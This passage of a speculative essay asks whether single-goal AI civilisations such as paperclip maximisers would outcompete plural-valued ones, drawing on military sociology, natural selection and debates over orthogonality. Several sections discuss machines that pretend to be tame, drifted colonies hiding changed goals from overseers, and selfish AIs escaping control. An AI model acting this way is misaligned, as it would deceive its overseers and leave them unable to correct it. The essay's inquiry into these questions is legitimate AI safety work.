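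Superorganisms would also be more dangerous in war. Shulman imagines two powers that can each destroy the other with a surprise attack, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Self-concerned individuals would face a 90% chance of death if they attacked. A superorganism would see the loss as temporary, because it could build new hardware and copy the survivors. A population that doubled every month would recover from a 90% loss in a little over three months.

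Biologists explain self-sacrifice among animals with a similar calculation. By Hamilton's rule, named after W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping relatives spreads if

*r* × *B* > *C*,

where *C* is what the helper loses, *B* is what the relative gains, and *r* measures how closely related they are. Both *B* and *C* count offspring. For full siblings *r* is one half, so helping has to bring the sibling more than twice what the helper loses. For exact copies *r* is 1, and any sacrifice that increases the total is worthwhile.

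Insect colonies show that relatives who are close but not identical can have conflicting interests. A honeybee worker can lay unfertilised eggs that become males. She is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's, so she has a reason to lay. The other workers, who are mostly her half-sisters, are more closely related to the queen's sons than to hers, and they eat most of her eggs. The colony stays together partly because of this policing. A civilisation of exact copies with a shared goal would not have this conflict. Its members wouldn't even need to be related, because a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would sacrifice itself for a stranger if this led to more paperclips.

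Shulman writes that the reason members are willing to die is not essential. They might have unusual views about personal identity or love their country as soldiers do. A desire to make paperclips would work as well, and so would a desire for the group to grow. His argument therefore suggests that civilisations with shared goals have an advantage over civilisations of self-concerned individuals, but not that paperclip makers have an advantage over a pure expander whose members all care about the whole.

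Shulman calls the essay a very brief sketch. Some of the benefits he describes depend on human weaknesses, and a machine that never gets tired or bored would gain little from being reset to its best hour. Resetting a colony's mind would also erase what it had learned about its surroundings since the last saved version. Shulman also recognised that competition could make goals less stable, because it might force groups to adopt changes that raised output but could alter what their members wanted.

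### Subjects who never shared the goal

A paperclip civilisation may include minds that never wanted paperclips. It might conquer aliens, or use emulations of the people who built it because copying them is easier than designing new workers. These subjects have an obvious reason to rebel. If they produce 10 units of metal a year and guarding them uses up 6, the civilisation would do better to give them 3 and have no guards. But they would have to trust it to keep giving them metal, and a paperclip maximiser would stop as soon as it no longer needed them.

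Human armies provide some evidence of how much disaffected subjects weaken a state. The political scientist Jason Lyall studied 250 conventional wars fought between 1800 and 2011 for his book *Divided Armies* (2020). He scored each army for inequality, based on the ethnic groups it contained and how the state had treated each one before the war. An army scores 0 if the state fully included every group, and 1 if the state had violently repressed all of them. Lyall compared these scores with how the armies fought.

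More unequal armies did worse in Lyall's analysis, which predicts a 75% chance of an unfavourable casualty ratio and mass desertion for armies with extreme inequality (Revkin, 2022, *The Costs of Social Inequality for Military Effectiveness*). Lyall gave three reasons in an interview with Mendez-Beck and Leaver (*Q&A with Members*). Soldiers from mistreated groups don't expect the state to reward their sacrifices. Soldiers from different groups trust each other less, so they share less information. Mistreatment also strengthens the ties within a group, so its members can more easily plan an escape together and hide it from their officers.

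Lyall's clearest example is the Mahdi state, in what is now Sudan. Its founder, the Mahdi, brought many tribes into his army and won independence in 1885. That army had an inequality score of about 0.01. His successor attacked many of the same tribes but kept conscripting their men, and the score rose to nearly 0.68. When Britain invaded in 1896, soldiers deserted and changed sides in large numbers, and the army killed some of its own men to make the others fight.

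Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2021) debated Lyall's book with him in *Roundtable XII-11*. Kristen Harkness pointed out that the second Mahdist army faced a much stronger enemy. The first had fought mostly Egyptians, and in two battles against British troops it too had lost far more men than it killed. Lyall replied that even then the first army had not suffered mass desertion. Harkness and Yuri Zhukov also complained that the book measured inequality on one side at a time. Lyall went back to his case studies and found that the side with the higher inequality score had performed worse in all but one.

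Alexander Downes noted that even in the most equal group, about a quarter of armies lost more soldiers than they killed, and more than a fifth suffered mass desertion. He also suggested that the real cause might be a ruler's dangerous rivals at home, whose presence could lead both to the exclusion of their groups and to a disloyal army. Lyall answered that exclusion often creates the danger.

If Lyall is right, revolt and foreign conquest are linked risks. A civilisation may control its mistreated subjects in peacetime but lose control of them when aliens attack. Lyall advises governments to look for such divisions in their enemies, and an alien power could offer the subjects better terms. It would have much more trouble winning over the maximiser's own copies, because it would have to convince them that changing sides would lead to more paperclips.

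Lyall also found that commanders of divided armies avoid tactics that require soldiers to make their own decisions. This would be a serious problem in an interstellar civilisation, where a colony can't wait for orders. A paperclip maximiser could use subjects close to home, where it could watch them, and send only copies of itself to the frontier.

A single-goal civilisation has one advantage over some plural-valued ones in dealing with subjects. During the American Civil War, the Confederacy badly needed soldiers but refused to enlist black men, because arming them would have contradicted the social order it was fighting for. The Union enrolled nearly 180,000. A paperclip maximiser would have no such prejudice. It would enlist anyone who increased the expected number of paperclips, as a pure expander would enlist anyone who helped it grow. But its offers might fail because, as Downes argues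 about wartime promises to excluded groups, a ruler can break them once the danger has passed. The ruler of Kokand, in Central Asia, offered tribes forgiveness in return for soldiers, but few accepted. Similar promises seem to have worked better in Ethiopia, where Lyall thinks less severe inequality made them easier to believe.

### A stake in the civilisation

A civilisation with many values can give more of its members something they want. Suppose a colony cares mainly about music and receives 30 units a year to spend on it. Independence would give it 60 units, but a revolt has only a 40% chance of success, and failure would leave it with nothing. Revolt is worth 24 units on average, so the colony stays. If the civilisation cut the colony's share to 20 units, the colony would have a reason to fight. Lyall says that diversity combined with real inclusion makes an army stronger. He found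 that the average army contained five ethnic groups, so human states have long had to manage this problem.

More values also mean more to argue about. Suppose artists, scholars and doctors divide 100 units equally, and any two of the groups can outvote the third. The artists and scholars could agree to take 50 each. The doctors could then offer the artists 60 to change sides, keeping 40 for themselves. Whatever the division, two of the groups can gain by taking the third's share. A constitution might stop this, but the groups would have to keep supporting it.

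France in 1940 is a possible example of this weakness. Its army had a low inequality score, about 0.04, but collapsed in six weeks, and two million of its soldiers surrendered. Downes cites research that attributes the collapse partly to the political division between left and right. Lyall agrees that his score leaves out divisions of class and ideology.

So plural values reduce the risk of revolt where members get a reasonable share and trust the arrangement to last, and increase it where they don't. Even a well-run plural-valued civilisation would probably have more internal conflict than one of copies that all wanted paperclips. It would compare better with a pure expander whose parts each wanted their own growth, because its members could value things that didn't require taking territory from each other.

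Identical copies have a different weakness. An argument or design flaw that turned one copy against the civilisation would probably turn every other copy that heard the argument or shared the flaw, and the rebels would cooperate as well as they had before. In a civilisation with plural values, by contrast, the scholars and doctors might still want to stop a revolt by the musicians.

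## Could copying errors turn loyal parts into rivals?

A copying error can turn a colony against its civilisation even if nobody has mistreated it or persuaded it to change sides. When a paperclip maximiser copies one of its probes, an error in the copy's goal could make it want as many probes as possible instead of paperclips. The copy wouldn't share metal with its neighbours or stop growing when they did, and it would pass the new goal on to its own copies. If those multiplied faster than the loyal probes, the civilisation could eventually consist mostly of rivals.

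If copying errors turned loyal parts into rivals, they would do so through natural selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced to three conditions. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich summarise them in *The Selfish Machine?* as variation, differences in fitness, and heredity. Individuals must differ from each other, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. Selection stops if a civilisation removes any one of these conditions.

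Differences in reproduction are hard to remove. A civilisation could give each colony a quota of new probes, but a colony whose goal had changed might ignore its quota. A strict quota would also slow a civilisation racing against aliens.

Inheritance is easier to limit. Each probe could carry a sealed file containing the original goal, and build its copies from that file instead of from its own mind. Changes in a probe's mind would then not pass to its copies, just as changes in an animal's skin or liver cells don't pass to its young. But a probe's descendants would still inherit any error in the file, and a probe that no longer wanted paperclips might rewrite the file.

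The remaining factor is variation. A civilisation would want its colonies to differ in their skills but not in their goals, so it would have to copy the goal very accurately.

### How often copies go wrong

Suppose each copying has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the goal. If each flight covers 100 light years, probes need about 1,000 generations to cross the Milky Way. The chance that a lineage has drifted by then is

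1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

Out of a billion lineages, about a million would have a different goal.

A million rebel colonies among a billion might not matter if they grew no faster than the rest. But small differences in growth compound. After 1,000 generations, a lineage that drifted at the start and grew 1% faster per generation would be about 21,000 times as large as a loyal one that began at the same size. If every copying error increased growth by that much, drifted colonies would by then outnumber loyal ones by about two to one.

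Most copying errors would probably be harmless or crippling. If only one error in 1,000 made a lineage grow faster, loyal colonies would still outnumber the rebels by nearly 500 to one after 1,000 generations, but the rebels would outnumber them by 44 to one after 2,000. Making these errors 1,000 times rarer would delay the takeover by only about 700 generations, unless they became so rare that probably none ever happened.

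A civilisation may be able to make errors that rare by copying the goal three times and keeping the version that at least two copies share. A wrong goal then survives only if at least two copies go wrong, which has a chance of about 3 × (0.000001)², or three in a trillion. The expected number of drifted lineages falls from a million to about three. This slightly overstates the risk, because two copies that went wrong in different ways would disagree, and the civilisation could discard all three and start again.

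The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but one faulty machine might make all three copies, or the original might be damaged before anyone copies it. If one error in 100 affects every copy in the same way, about 10,000 lineages drift, and comparing more copies doesn't help.

| Copies compared | Drifted lineages if errors are independent | Drifted lineages if one error in 100 affects every copy |
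|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 million | about 1 million |
| 3 | about 3 | about 10,000 |
| 5 | about 0.00001 | about 10,000 |

These figures are averages, and because lineages share ancestors, one early error could turn a whole region into a rival at once. A civilisation could reduce shared errors by using machines of different designs and keeping originals in several places, but accurate copying would also preserve any mistake in the original goal.

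Checking can make copying much more accurate. According to Boudry and Friederich, the machinery that copies DNA initially gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, but in cells like ours proofreading and repair reduce this to one in 10 billion or less. Computers also correct errors very well. But comparing copies only protects information that should stay the same, and a colony's mind has to learn. If its goal were spread through its whole mind, as a person's goals seem to be, learning might change the goal, and a comparison with the original would show differences everywhere.

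### Probes that eat other probes

Several researchers have modelled probes that go wrong by treating other probes as raw material. They proposed such predators as one explanation for why we see no alien probes near the Earth, since predators would keep the numbers down. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated this on a network of 500 stars. Ordinary probes multiply at each star up to a limit, predators multiply by consuming them, and both kinds spread to neighbouring stars.

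The populations of ordinary probes and predators either settled at steady levels or kept rising and falling, and many ordinary probes survived. Forgan therefore concluded that predators don't explain why we see no probes. But a paperclip maximiser could survive and still have far fewer probes than it would without predators. In one of Forgan's examples, a single star could support 20,000 ordinary probes, but his equations balance at 1,000, or 5% of that number, alongside about 430 predators.

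Forgan's predators are there from the start, so his simulation doesn't show how often copying errors would produce them. They also can't live on anything except other probes. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, thought this unlikely, because a probe that began eating other probes could presumably still mine asteroids. They describe the number of original probes, *x*, and the number of predators, *y*, by

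d*x*/d*t* = *αx* − *βxy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = *δxy* + (*A* − *γ*)*y* + *Bx*.

The originals multiply at rate *α*, predators eat them at a rate set by *β*, and a small fraction *B* turn into predators. The predators gain *δxy* from eating the originals, multiply at rate *A* by using raw materials, and die at rate *γ*. If *A* is larger than *γ*, the predators keep multiplying even when they have few originals to eat. Eventually they eat the originals faster than the originals can multiply, and the originals die out. This happens even if *B* is zero and there was only ever one mutation.

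In an example from Chen and colleagues, the originals grow at a rate of 0.99 on raw materials and the predators at only 0.75, but the predators still replace them. So a drifted lineage can win without being better at mining or building, if it can live off the loyal ones.

This model treats the whole galaxy as one place, where any predator can reach any probe. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, explains why distance protects the originals. Predators that arise east of the home star can't catch probes already travelling west at the same speed. They can only stop the originals from spreading past them. But once the originals reach the edge of the galaxy and stop, the predators can catch up. Wiley also questions the assumption that the originals are defenceless. If defence has the advantage, loyal colonies that could fight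 back might hold their own stars indefinitely.

One safeguard is a kill code that stops a probe from gathering resources once it no longer recognises the original design as its own kind. Chen and colleagues advise against it because linking resource gathering to recognition makes it more likely that one mutation will affect both, which might produce a predator that eats only the originals. The two populations might then rise and fall in cycles or stabilise, and the total number of probes would stop growing exponentially. The advice suits designers who want as many probes as possible and don't care what goals those probes have. A paperclip maximiser should prefer the cycles, because some of its loyal probes would survive.

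### Probes that wear out

Errors can also damage the machinery that makes the copies. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) describes a model in which each new generation of probes works only 95% as well as the one before. Worse probes take longer to build their successors, so the probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 years for the next 100. A probe that works less than 10% as well as the original can't build any successors, so the line ends after 45 generations. With stars 5 light years apart, it gets no further than about 225 light years from home.

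The 95% figure is only an illustration, and Kowald calls this a toy model. The model also treats every probe of the same generation as equally degraded, so it leaves out selection. If some lines of probes copied themselves more accurately, they would outlast the others.

The errors Kowald describes are in the hardware, and the software stays perfect. Damaged hardware could still lead to value drift, since a worn-out probe might also be worse at comparing copies of its goal. But decline isn't inevitable. Cells use their protein-building machinery to make more of that machinery, and above a certain level of accuracy the errors stop accumulating. Engineers could build probes that copy themselves this accurately too, but Kowald thinks they wouldn't bother, because checking every part slows replication and the engineers would die long before the distant probes failed. A paperclip maximiser that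 cares about the distant future would have a reason to be more careful.

### How large animals control their cells

Cancer is the closest biological case to a colony that drifts and outgrows its neighbours. A cell acquires errors that make it ignore the body's limits on growth, and its descendants inherit those errors. In the 1980s, the astronomers Sagan and Newman feared that mutated probes would become a technological cancer and convert the whole galaxy into probes. The physicist Frank Tipler had already suggested that designers could make a mutated probe incapable of working. Wiley thinks a checksum might be enough to do this. A checksum is a number calculated from a file, and it almost always changes if the file does.

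Wiley estimates that sending probes to every star in the galaxy would take about 100 billion copies, while a human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime. If copying a probe were as safe as dividing a cell, the risk of cancer among the probes would be about 1/100,000th of one person's. But this counts only the first visit to each star. If probes wore out every 10,000 years, replacing them for a billion years would also take about 10,000 trillion copies. The risk would then be similar to one person's, and at least a third of people in rich countries get cancer in their lifetime. Wiley expects engineers to do far better than evolution, which would lower the risk.

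Large animals show that bodies can evolve better defences against cancer. An elephant has far more cells than a mouse and lives much longer, but its risk of cancer is nowhere near proportionally higher. Elephants have about 20 copies of a gene that helps damaged cells to stop dividing or self-destruct, while humans have one.

This protection can also do harm, because a body needs new cells to repair itself. In one experiment, mice with an overactive version of the same gene had fewer tumours but aged early. The protection also becomes less effective with age. Cancer is much more common in old age, partly because errors have had longer to accumulate, and partly because natural selection only weakly favours protection after the age at which animals usually die or stop having young. A civilisation that planned to last for billions of years would have reason to keep devoting resources to protection.

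Cancer usually dies with the body it kills, although a few cancers spread from one animal to another, including one that dogs have been passing to each other for thousands of years. A rebel colony could outlive its civilisation, so the civilisation can't count on the rebels destroying themselves.

### Wild machines and tame ones

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AIs will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, whatever their makers want, and that selection usually favours selfishness. He imagines AIs that can rewrite their own values. Those that value only their own spread outcompete the rest, until all the successful ones want the same thing, a process he calls fitness convergence. He writes that a paperclip maximiser would not be very fit among AIs without "such senseless obsessions". This is close to Tyler's claim, but Hendrycks doesn't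 show how much the obsession would handicap a maximiser that was willing to delay making paperclips.

His argument about delegation applies more directly to colonies. If an AI gives part of its task to other AIs, they may want to preserve themselves or gain influence. Hendrycks compares them to gut bacteria, which help people digest food but can multiply out of control when antibiotics kill their competitors. Colonies might likewise stay loyal only while their neighbours are strong enough to stop them from spreading.

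Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs may meet the three conditions, but say this isn't enough to predict selfishness. Dog breeding meets them too, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders decide which dogs have puppies. They call a population domesticated if someone else controls its reproduction, and feral once it has escaped that control. They agree that AIs competing in the wild for many generations would probably become selfish and try to dominate, but they doubt that very intelligent machines would leave their own evolution to chance when they could plan it.

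A selfish machine might pretend to be tame so that its breeders keep it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a machine must already be selfish to want to do this, so deception doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. Copying errors could be the source. If an error made a colony stop wanting paperclips, the colony would realise that its neighbours would destroy it if they knew, so it would have a reason to hide the change.

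Planning also protects less than Boudry and Friederich suggest when the planners have different goals. A drifted colony would be as careful to pass on its new goal to its copies as a loyal colony would be to pass on the original. Each lineage could plan its own future perfectly while the faster ones gradually replaced the slower ones. To prevent this, loyal colonies would need to control how the drifted ones copied themselves. Hendrycks proposes a similar arrangement for AIs, in which a group bands together against any member that tries to exploit the others. He notes that this doesn't work if one agent is stronger than all the rest combined, so colonies would have to catch a drifted lineage while it was still small.

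### What policing costs each kind of civilisation

Policing doesn't have to be perfect if it is frequent enough. If a drifted colony makes two copies per generation and inspectors find and destroy 90% of them, an average of 0.2 copies survive, and the lineage soon dies out. If inspectors come only every four generations, the lineage has grown to 16 colonies by the time they arrive, and an average of 1.6 survive, so it keeps growing. Colonies that can hide their goals would be harder to catch.

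False alarms could do more damage than the rebels. Suppose inspectors wrongly condemn one in every million loyal colonies they check. If they checked a billion colonies every generation, they would destroy about 1,000 loyal ones per generation. If comparing copies had already reduced errors to three in a trillion, only one colony would drift about every 330 generations, so inspectors would destroy about 330,000 loyal colonies for every one that drifted. A second, independent test before destroying a colony would prevent most of these losses. Careful copying takes far fewer resources, because a goal takes up very little of a probe's memory.

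A paperclip maximiser is probably the easiest civilisation to police. Its goal is short, every loyal colony agrees on what counts as a departure from it, and the civilisation can redesign everything else. Tyler's healthy machines would have more to protect, because any accidental change to their heritable information might alter what a copy is trying to preserve. Before improving its designs, such a machine would have to decide which information it could change and still count the result as itself.

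A civilisation with many values would find it harder to say what counts as an error. Its members already disagree, and some will change their minds for good reasons. Inspectors who compared everyone with an original would destroy much of the diversity and freedom it may value. But each error would also do less harm, since a colony that stopped caring about music might still care about justice and knowledge.

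A pure expander that didn't mind value drift could do without this policing. If policing slowed its rivals by 1% per generation, the expander would build up the same 21,000-fold lead in 1,000 generations. If policing slowed them by one part in a million, the expander would be only 0.1% ahead after the same time. Its advantage could be decisive against a civilisation that has to inspect all its colonies, but would be tiny against one that only has to compare copies of a short goal. The expander would still have to keep its hardware from wearing out, and it would lose some of what it saved whenever its descendants fought or ate each other.

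## Would a very intelligent civilisation keep a narrow goal?

Perfect copying protects a goal only if the minds that hold it want to keep it. A civilisation whose only goal is to make paperclips could copy that goal without error and still abandon it, if its members became intelligent enough to find paperclips pointless. Nick Land expects something like this to happen to any very intelligent agent with an arbitrary goal.

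### What minds want and which minds win

Land starts from the instrumental goals that nearly every agent has, which he calls "Omohundro drives" after the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. *Of Machines and Monkeys*, by the blogger Pollack, quotes a post in which Land wrote that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", whereas most writers treat them as means to other ends. Land's evidence is that nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating instrumental ones. For example, people enjoy sugar for its own sake because it gave their ancestors energy. Land thinks the most important drive is intelligence, because it helps with all the others.

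Even if Land is right about where goals come from, a paperclip maximiser's goal could arise in the same way. People want paperclips as a means of holding paper together, and engineers could build a machine that pursued them for their own sake. Pollack accepts that human values may have begun as means to survival. But he argues that if nature contains no higher purpose, he is free to choose any goal he likes, and he would choose human happiness over intelligence.

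Land claims that minds come to value intelligence above everything else as they become more intelligent, and that a mind which improves itself for its own sake will outcompete minds that serve some other goal. These claims need separate evidence because either could be true without the other. For example, paperclip maximisers might all keep making paperclips their goal and then lose to machines that pursue self-improvement, or they might abandon that goal even without rivals.

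*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay by lumpenspace, defends a version of Land's view, mainly as a claim about which minds would win a competition. Lumpenspace accepts logical orthogonality, the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but rejects empirical orthogonality, the claim that its goal would plausibly survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. Lumpenspace predicts that the winners will increasingly pursue intelligence itself, but not that intelligent machines will be kind to humans or share any morality.

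### A pill that might change one's goals

The usual reply to Land is that an agent judges a change to its goal by its current goal. In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die.

Land changes the example so that the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he could understand only after taking it. Land thinks that a person who refuses this pill trusts something else more than intelligence. He considers this position self-defeating, because anyone who reasons about whether to trust reasoning already trusts it.

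A paperclip maximiser can avoid this trap. It can rely on reasoning to work out which choice leads to more paperclips without wanting to reason for its own sake. One of Land's readers also objected that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what preserving his values would involve.

The maximiser might still take the pill. Suppose it expects to make 100 units of paperclips without the pill. The pill would triple its output but carry a 50% chance of making it stop wanting paperclips. It would then expect to make 150 units with the pill, so it would take it. It would refuse if the risk were more than two in three. But if its rivals had already taken the pill and would leave it with only 10 units if it refused, it would accept any risk below about 97%.

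Now suppose it takes five such pills in a row. The expected number of paperclips rises to about 7.6 times the original, but out of 1,000 civilisations that made the same choices, only about 31 would still want paperclips. Narrow goals could therefore become rare among very intelligent civilisations even if each one had judged every change by its goal at the time. The other 969 wouldn't necessarily want intelligence, since the pills might have left some of them wanting staples. The result also depends on the risk. If each pill had only a 1% chance of changing the goal, 95% of the civilisations would keep it.

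A mind's goal might also change without its consent. One defender of Land's view imagined a revolt inside a single mind, in which a simple part scores possible futures while other parts make predictions and plans. The planning parts become more intelligent, develop their own drives and find ways around the scoring part, much as people use contraception to have sex without having children. The defender acknowledged that a critic could accept this and still expect the machine to settle on a final goal later and guard it. A machine that understood its own parts would also be much harder to subvert than an early one whose makers barely understood it.

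### Intelligence as a means and as an end

In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas argues that minds that want only to exist would outcompete minds with other goals. In the paper's example, several superintelligences make paperclips, and one of them loses that goal through an error and wants only to exist. Because it no longer wastes resources on paperclips, it gradually becomes better at existing than the others and displaces them. Berglas compares giving a machine a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person may keep it upright for a long time, but eventually a slight disturbance will knock it over, and it will never stand up again by itself.

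As with other copying errors, losing the goal matters sooner the more the goal slows growth. If one colony in a billion lost the goal and grew faster by one part in a trillion per generation as a result, its descendants would take about 20 trillion generations to equal the rest in number. Loyal colonies could also preserve the goal by destroying colonies that drifted from it.

Berglas also claims that existence is the only real final goal. On this view, an apple tree makes juicy apples because people look after trees that do, which helps the tree's genes survive. But an apple tree doesn't want anything, so existence is its goal only in the sense that trees without useful traits died out. A paperclip maximiser that survived for a billion years would have existence as its goal in the same sense, even if it wanted nothing but paperclips.

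The winner that Berglas predicts wants to exist, while Land's wants to become more intelligent. By Tyler's standard, a love of intelligence is an added value like any other, and it can slow a civilisation down. Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of energy and uses *t* of them for thinking and the rest for building. If its skill is √*t*, its growth is

(100 − *t*) × √*t*.

A pure expander would use about 33 units for thinking and grow by 385. A patient paperclip maximiser would do the same, because growth now means more paperclips later. A civilisation that loved thinking might use 60 units for it and grow by only 310. Its disadvantage would increase as it ran out of useful things to discover. If skill rose only with the tenth root of *t*, about 9 units of thinking would be best for growth, and a civilisation that still used 60 would grow about half as fast as one that had cut back to 9.

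In *Invisible Frameworks*, Yudkowsky answers Roko that nobody should drive around with no destination just because travel is useful. This also counts against Land's prediction, because someone who drives for its own sake keeps burning fuel after a driver with a destination would have stopped.

Lumpenspace accepts that a paperclip maximiser could do science and gather resources without valuing them as ends, but argues that this doesn't show whether its motives would hold up as well when it met new ideas and unexpected dangers. A love of thinking could help if a civilisation underestimated the value of research. If the paperclip maximiser wrongly believed that 10 units of thinking were enough, it would grow by 285 under the original formula, and the civilisation that loved thinking would overtake it. But Land's prediction would hold in general only if intelligent agents kept making this mistake.

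Thinking also uses energy, so simpler competitors might win. A commenter on the essay gave the example of ants, which are very successful without being very intelligent. Small programs that could replicate using few resources and copy useful tricks from each other might beat a brilliant machine by being fast, numerous and varied. Someone replied in the comments that ants are not competing with humans for the universe, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

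Another reader thought that selection would remove any intelligence whose benefits didn't outweigh the resources it used. In a civilisation with nothing useful left to discover, this might favour probes just clever enough to copy themselves and consume energy. Others answered that intelligence also helps find new sources of energy, and that more probes would not make up for bad strategy in a war with aliens. The winners might combine a few very intelligent minds with many simple probes. A paperclip maximiser could easily adopt this arrangement, because it doesn't value intelligence for its own sake.

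### The price of keeping a narrow goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists what a paperclip maximiser would have to do to keep its goal and still win. Much like any ambitious civilisation, it must learn enough science and strategy to beat its rivals, and defend itself against those that pursue general capability more directly. But it must also keep the idea of a paperclip meaningful as its picture of the world changes, still care about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable.

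Lumpenspace finds it contradictory to imagine a mind that can conquer everything but never notices that its goal is an accident. But the mind could notice this and not care. People who learn that evolution made them love their children don't usually stop loving them. Lumpenspace also accepts that a machine could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it. Similarly, a machine could understand where its own goal came from without giving it up.

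Refusing useful changes could be a more serious handicap. Suppose 100 upgrades would each make a civilisation 1% more productive, and a paperclip maximiser refuses ten of them because they would endanger its goal. It ends up nearly 10% less productive than a rival that accepts them all. Lumpenspace doesn't estimate how many useful upgrades would require a change of goal. A pure expander that wanted to preserve its own heritable information would have to refuse some upgrades too.

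Human history is the essay's evidence that intelligence changes the goals it serves. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but they use contraception, build monasteries and particle colliders, and care about fictional characters. This suggests that goals drift, but it doesn't show that they drift towards intelligence. Monasteries and contraception leave people with fewer descendants, and the essay's other examples include people who ruin their lives over chess. Unlike evolution, a paperclip maximiser could also write down its goal and check whether its successors still shared it.

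Lumpenspace names several findings that would count against this view:

- More capable AI models keep exactly the goals they were trained for, even when their picture of the world changes greatly.
- Systems that can modify themselves protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general desire for more options.
- Agents that seek intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments.
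- Reflection doesn't usually unsettle narrow goals in humans or AIs.

Lumpenspace adds that the view would be much less comforting if a single agent took control and fixed a narrow goal before selection could act.

One sympathetic reader had trouble making the prediction concrete enough to bet on. A model that fails to keep the goal it was trained to pursue may never have acquired it, so researchers would have to show that it had the goal and then lost it by thinking. In a fair contest, a narrow agent and one that seeks intelligence would also have to start with equal abilities, or the result might have nothing to do with their goals.

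### Beliefs and values that change together

The essay draws on Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who takes a position between Land and his critics. Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that minds don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. On this view, greater intelligence would change a mind's values, but different minds would not all end up with the same ones.

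Taylor argues that behaviour alone doesn't distinguish beliefs from values. Suppose two machines must each choose which of two planets to mine, and only one planet has metal. Machine A thinks each planet is equally likely to have it, but values paperclips from the northern planet twice as much. Machine B values all paperclips equally, but thinks the northern planet is twice as likely to have the metal. Both give the northern planet twice as much weight, so they make the same choices. If greater intelligence changes a machine's beliefs, it may also change what another observer would call a value.

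Taylor also uses the example of logical induction, a method of giving probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Some statements can't be proved or disproved from a given set of axioms, so two programs may always give them different probabilities. But each program keeps adjusting its probabilities to fit its other conclusions. The probabilities don't stay fixed, as values would under strong orthogonality, or converge on a single answer, as Land would expect. Taylor thinks values may behave the same way and guesses that they come close to converging, but admits that it is unclear what this guess measures.

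If Taylor is right, a paperclip maximiser that became more intelligent might end up with a slightly different but still arbitrary goal. It wouldn't necessarily become a pure expander. It would have to decide whether the new goal was value drift or a better understanding of what it had always wanted.

### When steel turns out to be atoms

Suppose a paperclip maximiser believes that steel consists of solid grains as wide as a wire, and therefore that nobody could make a paperclip much lighter than a gram. Then it discovers atoms. It can easily describe its existing paperclips in the new terms. Each consists of about 10²² atoms, mostly iron, in a familiar shape. They still hold paper together, and it has as many of them as before.

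A paperclip maximiser would have difficulty applying its goal to objects it had never imagined. If only the shape matters, 10,000 atoms in the right arrangement might count as a paperclip, and the steel in one ordinary paperclip would make about 10¹⁸ of these. If a paperclip has to hold paper, none of them count. The maximiser's old goal doesn't settle the question, because the maximiser had no concept of an atom when it formed the goal, and learning more physics won't settle it either.

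The maximiser can't just choose the definition that gives the highest number, because that rule would also let it call every atom a paperclip and stop work, which its present goal gives it no reason to do. It could treat the two definitions as rival theories and multiply each count by the probability that its definition is right. But even with a one-in-a-million chance that tiny paperclips counted, making them would give an expected count a trillion times higher. It could also divide its steel between the two kinds, but the old goal doesn't specify how much each should get.

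Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for carrying old values into a new picture of the world, and counts this as one of several arguments for the obliqueness thesis. Taylor would reconsider that argument if someone found such a method. Taylor also suspects that paperclips are a natural concept for minds of roughly human intelligence and a less natural one for more intelligent minds.

This problem need not slow the maximiser down much while it has rivals. It needs metal and energy whichever definition it chooses, so it could store a description of its original goal with some sample paperclips and let a few minds study the question. It would have to decide sooner only if growth used up something that one of the definitions required.

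Disagreement between colonies could do more damage. If one colony decided to make tiny paperclips and its neighbour decided to make ordinary ones, they would have different final goals even though neither had made a copying error. The civilisation could avoid this by having every colony agree, before leaving home, to wait for the capital's decision. A delay of 100,000 years would matter little to colonies that planned to wait billions of years before making paperclips.

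A pure expander has the same problem with "itself". If it thought of itself as a particular collection of matter, it would learn that iron atoms of the same kind are interchangeable. It might then define itself as a pattern of information, but would still have to say which changes to the pattern it could survive. Berglas imagines three AIs, Alice, Bob and Carol, that share computers and exchange improved parts until they are almost the same. Then Alice keeps a new part secret, so Bob and Carol take over her computers and add the part to their own minds. It is unclear whether any of Alice has survived, and Berglas doubts that counting separate minds would even be meaningful in such a world.

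"Growth" is just as unclear. A pure expander could measure it by mass, energy, computing power or the number of copies of itself. If it counted copies, it would face the same choice as the maximiser with its tiny paperclips. It could compress its heritable information to a thousandth of the size and store a thousand times as many copies in the same matter, but it would have to decide whether the compressed version was still itself.

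The pure expander may have to work out what it is trying to preserve sooner than the paperclip maximiser does. During the race it will have chances to merge with other minds or replace its own parts, and it can't tell whether these changes would help it survive until it has settled that question. The maximiser only has to check whether the result would still want paperclips. Land's intelligence seeker would also have to decide whether to favour speed, breadth or accurate prediction when it couldn't improve all three. A simple replicator with no concept of itself would avoid these questions, but it also couldn't plan for its own survival.

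A civilisation with many values would have more concepts to reconsider. If new physics undermined its idea of free will, for example, it might have to rethink what it valued about freedom, but it could go on caring for its members and making music. A paperclip maximiser that could no longer make sense of paperclips would have no other goal to pursue.

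## Could a single-goal civilisation avoid competition altogether?

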